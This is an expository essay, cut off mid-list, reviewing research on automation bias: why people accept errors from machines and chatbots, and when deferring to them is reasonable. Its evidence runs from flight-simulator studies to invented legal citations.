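People bid less the more errors they had seen, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They bid 23 cents after seeing the tool fail on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing it fail on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Given the experiment's size, easy mistakes are unlikely to lower bids much more than hard ones do, but a difference of three or four cents remains possible.

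Two of the other results do point towards a penalty. Easy mistakes lowered people's questionnaire ratings of how useful AI is to them more than hard mistakes did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy mistakes bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. The researchers found the second result while exploring the data rather than testing a prediction, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

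These findings conflict less with Dreyfuss and Raux's than they first appear to. Participants in the diagram experiment could see which kind of task the tool failed on. Someone who noticed that it failed only on simple diagrams should have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear. They compare such a tool to a calculator, which doesn't confuse people even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation.

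The bids also varied surprisingly little with the number of errors. When the prize is 50 cents, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25, but the bids differed by only six cents. This may be partly because participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they could fail even with a good tool.

### Uneven ability in late 2026

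These experiments measured people's inferences about the AI of their time, which had different weaknesses from today's. Dreyfuss and Raux could cite a version of ChatGPT that had passed a business-school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". AI's abilities are still uneven in late 2026, but both the tasks it does well and the tasks it fails are much harder.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It implies that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that the proof covers every number of dimensions, whereas mathematicians had proved only the two-dimensional case, and that it also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The models produced the proof on 18 October, and a version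 that the proof-checking program Lean could verify was ready the next day. In December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in the study of shapes. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the counterexample on which the disproof depends.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies. In each, AI systems had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper, and that paper's authors judged the result. The systems did all the engineering without human help. A person who could do that would presumably make an excellent AI researcher, but the authors rejected both results. Since people tend to trust longer explanations more, a detailed report could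 easily make a failed project look like a success.

The proof and the research projects may have come from different systems, which could explain part of the contrast. Open-ended research is also hard for people, although researchers had managed it in the two papers and nobody had proved the conjecture in 35 years. Two projects are also too few to show how often such systems fail.

One likely reason for the gap is that a computer can check a proof. Developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers, let it make thousands of attempts, and keep the ones that pass. Judging a new research idea is slower and less certain. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that AI systems have recently made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but describes these tasks as too narrow to show whether AI can do research.

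A problem's reputation can also mislead people about how hard it is. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once they hear that it is hard, and he expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to such problems. A solution may therefore impress people partly because so few had tried to find one. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI with a new task may do better to consider how easily the result can be checked than how hard people find the task. Easy checking does not guarantee that the AI will do the task well, as ChatGPT's mistakes on school mathematics showed, but it lets a user find out whether an answer is right.

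## How assumed competence turns into accepted errors

Many people don't check a machine's answer even when they can. Automation bias, which is relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* made this error when their display kept showing the ship on course as it drifted away. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it, as the driver on the Bavarian footpath did.

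Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine closely enough. A night watchman who never checks the boiler gauge is complacent even if the boiler never fails. Cognitive offloading means deliberately giving part of a task to a tool while still thinking about the result, as when someone uses a calculator for a long sum. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast offloading with "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. An observer can't easily tell these habits apart while the machine is right.

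### A simulated flight with an imperfect assistant

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias, which compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer's help to people who did it without. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red.

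Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid failed to respond to 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% of the same events for students without it. The aided students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

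The abstract of the 1999 paper emphasises that people without the aid did better at monitoring. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students scored higher. Skitka's averages make it possible to work out where they gained and lost:

| Events handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
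| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. (The researchers counted any response to a missed event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button, so the second row slightly overstates how well both groups did.) If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop being useful once its reliability fell to about 80%. A 2007 estimate put the limit at about 70%.

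On average, the students underestimated the aid. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, when the actual figure for each was 94%. They still relied on it too much. But students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges.

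Students who followed a wrong instruction might not have looked at the gauge, or they might have looked and trusted the computer more. To find out which was more likely, Skitka gave people written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power station, each stating the computer's recommendation, the gauge readings and how reliable each source was. People given all this information showed no general preference for the computer, and when both sources recommended action, they followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had mostly not looked at the gauge.

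That conclusion is plausible, but reading a scenario is much easier than steering while watching four gauges. In the scenarios, when one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, people tended to act if acting seemed low-risk. The aid's wrong instructions were always to press a button, so some errors of commission may have come from a preference for action rather than faith in the computer.

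In a later experiment with the same task, 48 pairs made as many errors as 48 people working alone. The co-pilots had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the screen, which may have left them little attention to spare.

### Attention as the common cause

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of such experiments, argues that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, a person steering with a joystick is likely to take attention away from gauges that a computer already monitors.

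Experience can then strengthen the habit. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer, a pattern researchers call learned carelessness. The more reliable a machine is, the fewer failures people see that would remind them to check it. Complacency falls sharply when a machine's reliability varies over time instead of staying constant. The first failure that people notice also reduces their trust, which recovers only slowly.

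Professionals are susceptible too. In one of the studies, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, because people can also over-rely on an aid when they have only one task. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that automation bias depends more on mental load than on multitasking, and is more likely when checking the machine is complicated. For example, someone whose only task is to read a long legal contract can still neglect to check the aid's output.

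### Following a robot through smoke

In an experiment at Georgia Tech, participants had to get out of a building. Paul Robinette and his colleagues first had each of the 26 participants follow a robot to a meeting room, fill in a questionnaire and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for half of the participants it performed badly on the way to the room.

The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. According to CBS News, the robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", lit up and pointed to a route at the back of the building, although a nearby doorway had exit signs. All 26 people followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform badly. Most said afterwards that following it meant they trusted it, and some mentioned the sign on the robot.

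The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. Schneier (2016) notes in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The smoke and alarm therefore seem to have mattered, though the simulations may also have differed in other ways.

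A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that participants treated the robot as a stand-in for the person who had told them to follow it. This objection is serious because people in a university experiment have good reason to think that staff would not let a robot lead them into a fire, and that the alarm might be part of the experiment. Their answers afterwards don't settle the matter, because someone who trusted the robot only because the university had put it there could still honestly say they trusted it. Comparing the robot with a plain arrow on the wall would show how much the robot itself contributed.

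It is also unclear whether the 26 people made a mistake. The robot's route was unfamiliar, but nothing showed that it was wrong. The follow-up trials, though small and exploratory, are better evidence of accepted errors. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. According to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), participants began to question the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency. They apparently did not treat its earlier mistakes as evidence of how well it would guide an evacuation, although both tasks required it to find the way.

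### Adopting a chatbot's answers

Shaw and Nave tested how often people accept wrong answers from a language model when they are free to ignore it. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. The best-known example asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

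Psychologists often explain such mistakes by distinguishing fast intuition ("System 1") from slow deliberation ("System 2"). Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain, which can assist the other two or take over from them. Their behavioural results do not depend on this addition. A person who copies a neighbour's homework also uses reasoning from outside their own brain, and we can describe that without a third system.

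In their first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with the chatbot GPT-4o on the screen beside each puzzle. Those with the chatbot could ask it anything or ignore it. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation in both cases.

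People consulted the chatbot on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were therefore poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap was only 13 percentage points, close to the 11 points in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

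The 79.8% overstates how much harm the wrong answers did, because the chatbot made the same mistake that many people make on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it affected only those who consulted it, they lost a right answer about 27% of the time (14.3 ÷ 0.528). On this estimate, roughly a third of the wrong answers that people accepted replaced a right one. Most of the others replaced a different mistake or confirmed the same one.

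People with AI were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. They got no feedback in this experiment, so they could not have learned from their results that the chatbot was making mistakes.

If right and wrong AI answers were equally common, people with AI would solve about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would still help, because people working alone were wrong more than half the time. The researchers had to interfere with GPT-4o to make it fail so often, so a participant who had previously found it good at puzzles may have had good reason to believe it was competent, even though that belief was false in this experiment.

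### Less time, more reward

Shaw and Nave expected people to rely on AI more when they were in a hurry. In their second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which measured how well people did alone.

Time pressure reduced accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. People did not consult the chatbot more often when hurried (49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% when not), and they followed its wrong answers at nearly the same rate (72.3% and 74.6%). Hurried people were less likely to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one, which suggests that they lacked the time to work it out. Those who ran out of time also got no credit, so part of the fall in accuracy was unrelated to how they reasoned.

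When the AI was right, it could make up for the lost time. Among hurried people who used it at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. But people chose how often to use it, and frequent users also trusted AI more and enjoyed hard thinking less. They may have scored differently from the others even without AI.

In the third experiment, run online with 450 people, some participants had a stronger reason to get the answers right. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. The others got neither reward nor feedback. Participants who got both rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from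 wrong ones rather than just rejecting more advice.

Accuracy in the first and third experiments compares like this:

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| **Third, no reward or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| **Third, reward and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that reward and feedback reduced cognitive surrender but did not eliminate it. However, the table shows no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong AI answers. Compared with working alone, those answers lowered unrewarded people's scores by about 12 points and rewarded people's by about 19. The difference between these losses could be chance, since the unaided figures come from one puzzle per person. Rewarded people solved more puzzles by themselves, so they had more right answers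 to lose. On average, a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped them.

The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people got both. People can learn from feedback that the AI makes mistakes, while money gives them a reason to look for them. Even with both, when people asked for the AI's answer and it was wrong, they followed it more than half the time, although with only seven puzzles they had few chances to learn. They were also as confident about the puzzles the AI got wrong as about those it got right.

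### Believing the machine or saving effort

Accepting a wrong answer does not prove that someone believed the machine was competent. They may have thought that checking was not worth the trouble, or not thought about it at all. Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender cannot separate these cases. They counted it as surrender when a person consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer, and as offloading when the person rejected that answer and solved the puzzle. Someone who consulted the chatbot, thought hard about the bat and the ball, and still arrived at 10 cents would therefore count as having surrendered. Of the cases in which people consulted a wrong chatbot, 73.2% were classed as surrender and 19.7% as offloading.

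Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They dispute the traditional view that over-trust explains automation bias, though they agree that trust matters. In a study of dermatologists, trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on an AI. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, although some of the remainder must come from the difficulty of measuring trust with a questionnaire.

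In some studies, people's reliance on a system did not match their belief in it. Radiologists in a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues rated diagnostic advice as worse when it supposedly came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. A 2025 study by Alami and colleagues suggested that people may over-rely on a system to reduce their mental load. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce overreliance under some conditions, and argued that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit. This suggests that belief is not the only reason people accept answers, since otherwise making answers easier to check should make little difference.

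Expertise also makes checking easier. In a study of 27 radiologists that Romeo and Conti describe, inexperienced readers assessed 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers scored 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience protected them considerably, but they still scored much lower when the suggestion was wrong. The result does not favour either explanation, since experts may both check more easily and trust their own judgement more.

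Three of the reviewed studies found no automation bias. In one, 124 police officers assessed descriptions of incidents and tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement. This is confirmation bias, a preference for whatever supports an existing opinion. It could account for some of the errors in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where the AI's wrong answer was also the first one that comes to mind. Romeo and Conti argue that confirmation bias does not explain why people who are reluctant to use an AI still follow its mistakes, as Gaube's radiologists did.

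The evidence that people accept errors to avoid the effort of checking is fairly strong. Skitka's students thought their aid was less reliable than it was and still failed to check it, while people who could see the gauge readings without any effort chose sensibly. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they had money at stake, though feedback may have been responsible. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting the chatbot's mistakes, as one would expect if the puzzles took them less effort.

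The wish to save effort does not alone explain why people became more confident when they had the chatbot. Someone who copies an answer to save time has no reason to feel surer of it. People who said they trusted AI also consulted it more and followed more of its wrong answers, although they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have influenced what they said. In the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, labeling advice "AI" was enough to make people follow it more, even though the label did not change how much work it took to check the advice.

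The two explanations are compatible. A person who wants to save effort still needs to think the machine's answer is good enough to use, and believing the machine is nearly always right makes checking seem pointless. An experiment that varied the reward for accuracy and the machine's stated reliability separately would show how much saving effort and trusting the machine each contribute. Whether skipping a check is reasonable depends on how often the machine is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

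### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who submit false citations risk a fine and public embarrassment, and they can usually look up a case in minutes. Some have still filed documents citing cases that a language model invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline in New York over a knee injury. In 2023 his lawyers opposed the airline's request to dismiss the case by citing several court decisions that nobody else could find. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT.

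Schwartz had looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. He then asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT said yes. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also produced. Schwartz told the judge he had believed that the program "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He had thought of it as a kind of search engine, which can return an irrelevant document but does not normally write a new one.

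In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to the judges ChatGPT had named as authors of the invented opinions. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the opinions after the court and the airline had questioned them. He did not punish them simply for using AI, which he said could be a proper tool for lawyers.

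The two lawyers relied on the invented cases for different reasons. If Schwartz's account is true, it is a clear example of assumed competence. He had evidence that something was wrong, but he explained it away by supposing that the missing decision was unpublished or hard to get. LoDuca signed the document without checking the cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of many years, so he could pass on ChatGPT's mistakes without having any opinion about ChatGPT.

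Such filings have become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material, which had more than 500 entries by November 2025. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves and had no easy access to a legal database. Charlotin's database cannot provide an error rate, but it shows that people kept making the mistake long after *Mata* made it famous.

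## When deferring to a machine is reasonable

Lawyers should look up the cases they cite, but nobody can check everything. People ride in lifts without inspecting the cables and let calculators work out square roots, and this usually goes well. One could therefore argue that deferring to machines is not a bias. On this view, deferring is often the best policy, even if it means accepting some errors, because most devices work, checking them takes effort, and many systems are more accurate than their users.

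### The case for deference

Most devices work, so someone who expects a new one to work will usually be right. But people learned this mainly from machines whose failures are obvious. A broken lift stops moving, whereas someone who gets a false answer from a language model may never find out, and will then remember it as another success.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what people learn about an adviser when they do or don't find out whether its advice was right. In one experiment, students discussed five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with a language model. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time with some students and the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it tried to talk every student out of a correct answer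 they had been about 95% sure of. Among students who had been told the right answer after each conversation, the model succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, it succeeded 38% of the time if it had been right before and 48% if it had been wrong, which is not a significant difference. Years of satisfied use are therefore weak evidence that a machine is competent if the user never found out which of its answers were right.

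Many systems are also more accurate than their users. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis, recommending treatment and managing chronic conditions among the tasks at which language models outperform physicians. A summary of an essay in the medical journal JAMA, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), adds that a physician who supervises an AI may sometimes make the results less accurate.

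A system that is better on average can still be worse in some cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players chose AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Together they did better than either the people or the AIs alone, and in 5.5% of cases they found the right answer when neither the players nor the AIs had started with it. The questions favoured teamwork because their writers had looked for ones on which people and AI had different weaknesses. Still, the result shows that deferring to a good system can be worse than combining its answers with one's own.

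Even when deferring to a machine is the best policy, the person's belief in its competence may be unwarranted, and this matters when something changes. An accountant who stopped checking a program's sums after finding no mistakes in thousands of them has a reason to start again when the firm installs a different program. If she had never checked because she assumed computers are always right, the change would give her no reason to start.

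### When a check is worth the effort

Checking does take effort, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much it is likely to save. Let p be the chance that the machine's output is right, d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the cost of an error and k the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

(1 − p) × d × L > k.

A check is worth making when the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost. Suppose a program reads invoices, a mistake costs £1,000, and a clerk can spend £5 worth of time on a check that catches half of all mistakes. If the program is right 98% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × £1,000 = £10 on average, so the clerk should make it. If the program is right 99.5% of the time, a check saves only £2.50, so the clerk should pay the invoice without checking it. At 99%, the average saving equals the cost of the check.

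People usually have some idea of what a mistake would cost and how long a check would take, but they seldom know p. The clerk would need the results from hundreds of invoices to tell 98% accuracy from 99.5%. The rule also requires the accuracy for the task at hand, and an overall figure is misleading for language models because they are much better at some tasks than others. Suppose 95% of the invoices are routine and the program reads 99.8% of them correctly, while the other 5% are handwritten and it reads 94% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is then 99.5%, and a clerk who relied on that figure would check none of them. That would be right for the routine invoices, where a check saves only £1 on average, but checking a handwritten one saves an average of £30.

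The chance of catching an error varies too. For a beginner who would notice only one mistake in ten, a £5 check is worthwhile only if the program's accuracy is below 95%. Even when the check isn't worthwhile, the beginner need not trust the answer, since asking somebody more experienced may be a better use of the money.

The rule also assumes that a check never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If the clerk does this to one right answer in every hundred, and each such mistake also costs £1,000, checking a program that is right 98% of the time loses an average of £9.80 per answer. That cancels nearly all of the £10 that checking saves, before counting the clerk's time. A physician who overrules a very accurate AI can do harm in the same way.

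People rely on AI less when money is at stake, though not by much. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. In one of their five experiments, people without AI declined 32% of the questions, while those who could ask an AI declined only 2%. When right answers earned money and wrong ones lost it, people declined 41% without AI and 8% with it. Those with AI also asked it about fewer questions, an average of 4.5 out of six instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI got 27% or 28% right.

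Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational. For their film questions, they used a model that was wrong almost every time, so that sensible delegation to a reliable tool could not explain their results. They also tried three leading models, which often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so it was reasonable for participants to expect an AI to know about films. The participants had a fair idea of p for AI in general but no way of knowing it for this model and these questions. Their experience shows how badly a reasonable expectation can mislead people when it is false.

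### Experiments in which the machine is often wrong

Researchers who study how often people accept a machine's errors need many errors, so they often use machines much less accurate than the ones people rely on every day, as Shaw and Nave did with their chatbot. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, 748 of 1,428 recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong ones, so accepted errors made up 26% of all their decisions. If the AI had been wrong 2% of the time and participants had accepted the same share of its errors, the figure would have been 1%.

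A machine's error rate can determine whether it helps or harms, as with the aid in Skitka's flight task. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a paper from Columbia University, reports that a language model's explanations improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations do more good than harm only when the AI is right more than 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). Laypeople would lose four points on average with an AI that was right half the time and gain 11 with one that was right 95% of the time. Physicians in the study did not lose accuracy when the advice was wrong.

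On the other hand, people may be worse at catching errors when errors are rare. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the model argued in the final conversation for a wrong answer to a question the student was unsure about. Of the 24 students for whom it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 23 accepted the wrong answer, compared with 15 of the 21 for whom it had been right in two of the four. These groups are small, and four conversations are a short history. If the pattern holds, though, people have less reason to check a very reliable machine, because it makes fewer errors and they are less likely to notice them. They would still accept far fewer errors from the more reliable machine overall. Out of 1,000 answers, users would accept about ten errors from an AI that was wrong 1% of the time, at the higher acceptance rate, and about 355 from one that was wrong half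 the time, at the lower rate.

In the mammogram experiment, 27 radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions from a system that had at first appeared reliable. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review warns against applying the results directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A hospital that discovered a tool was wrong on 30% of cases would probably stop using it.

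### Whether people follow a human's wrong advice too

In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, physicians scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong advice misleads people whoever gives it. If a colleague's errors would have misled the physicians just as much, the trial shows that they trust advice, but not that they trust machines in particular.

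People would show a bias specific to machines if they accepted wrong advice more often when told it came from a machine than when told it came from an equally able person.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) came close to this design. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the physicians thought it came from an AI and half from an experienced radiologist. Physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the others misdiagnosed both cases in which the advice was wrong. No group worked without advice, so we can't tell how many would have misdiagnosed those cases anyway.

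Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, did include such a group. Their 370 students judged whether 16 job applicants met a list of criteria. Some had advice from "Julia Schmid", a new colleague, and some had the same advice from "AI-Hire", software new to the company. The advice was right 75% of the time. Students without advice judged 68% of the applicants correctly. Those with advice judged 73% correctly when it was right and 58% when it was wrong. Wrong advice did not do significantly more damage when it came from the software, and the result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with human resources workers.

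Advice can also be morally wrong. In a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI (cited in Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*).

Other experiments did find that the label mattered, but not always in the machine's favour. Klingbeil and colleagues found that people followed advice more when they knew it came from an AI. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of predictions about the 2024 Olympics, information labelled "AI" made people slightly more confident than information labelled "expert". But in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer over AI advice than over human advice and seemed to need more evidence before deciding whether to accept it. If people had a strong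 general bias towards machines, it should have shown up more consistently in these experiments.

The objection is therefore largely right about labels. But people and machines also word their advice differently, and experiments that change only the label don't measure the effect of this. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, either GPT-5 or another participant was told to argue for a given answer. When that answer was right, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people who had disagreed, and the human advisers persuaded 65%. When it was wrong, GPT-5 persuaded 63% and the humans 33%. The wider gap for wrong answers could be chance, but it fits the idea that people often stumble when they defend a false claim, while a language model stays fluent.

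The label can hardly explain the model's advantage, since the researchers called both the model and the human advisers "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to the model recognised it as an AI. But about half of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as the others who talked to a human. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. The human advisers were amateurs, and an expert or a practised liar might have done as well as the model.

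### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that is better than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were especially reluctant to use a statistical algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. This reaction has some basis, because an algorithm will usually repeat a mistake on an identical case whereas a person may learn, but that is a poor reason to choose the forecaster who makes more mistakes.

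In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that laypeople followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

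The two results are compatible if, as Dzindolet's group proposed, people expect a lot of a machine until they see it fail. Jones and colleagues' comparison with human advisers fits this explanation. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. In the last, it persuaded 90% if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. The corresponding figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, so a poor record reduced their persuasiveness much less. But their persuasion rate had less room to fall, and they may have explained even their right answers badly.

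MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 earlier studies that offers another way to reconcile the findings. On average, people had a fairly small preference for AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and a larger preference for humans otherwise (d = 0.50). *Not all AI is created equal*, which combines experiments with 76,142 people over two decades, found a small average preference against AI (d = 0.21). Robots drew the most negative responses in this second analysis but relatively favourable ones in the first. Studies spanning two decades also cannot show much about current AI.

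More recent evidence suggests that people prefer human advisers in theory but readily come to trust an AI when they talk to one. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people said whether they would rather get advice from a person or an AI on ten topics, and they favoured AI only on technology. Maier and colleagues had people discuss with an adviser how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Those who talked to ChatGPT-5.5 found their adviser much more trustworthy than those who talked to another participant did (d = 0.92). But their donations did not differ significantly from those of people who had talked to a human or to nobody. People can trust a machine more without relying on it more, at least when the decision is about their own money and has no correct answer.

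Experts and people with a high opinion of their own ability are the most likely to underestimate AI. According to the JAMA essay's summary, algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. In an experiment with 249 people that Koch describes, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations that they should have accepted. Gor and colleagues' quiz players missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of the cases in which it could have helped them, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only 1.7%. When players and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless as a guide to who was right.

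The players missed far more correct suggestions, 64.5%, when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but siding with the majority is usually sensible when nobody knows which adviser is better. The players also had some success judging their AI teammates. They could silence an AI that kept answering too early and losing points, and eight of the nine teams scored more by doing so than they would have otherwise. But they made most of these decisions later than they should have, after the AI had already lost points.

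## Whether teaching people about AI's limits works

The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments learned which AI teammates to silence by losing points because of them. Schools, employers and governments want people to learn this judgement before they lose anything, so they teach AI literacy, the knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail, and how to use and check them. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue that calibrating trust is fundamentally a learning problem. In their view, people who lack an accurate picture of what a system can do fall back on rules of thumb, old attitudes and superficial cues.

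The argument that lessons will improve people's decisions has four premises:

1. People trust AI too much because they know too little about it.
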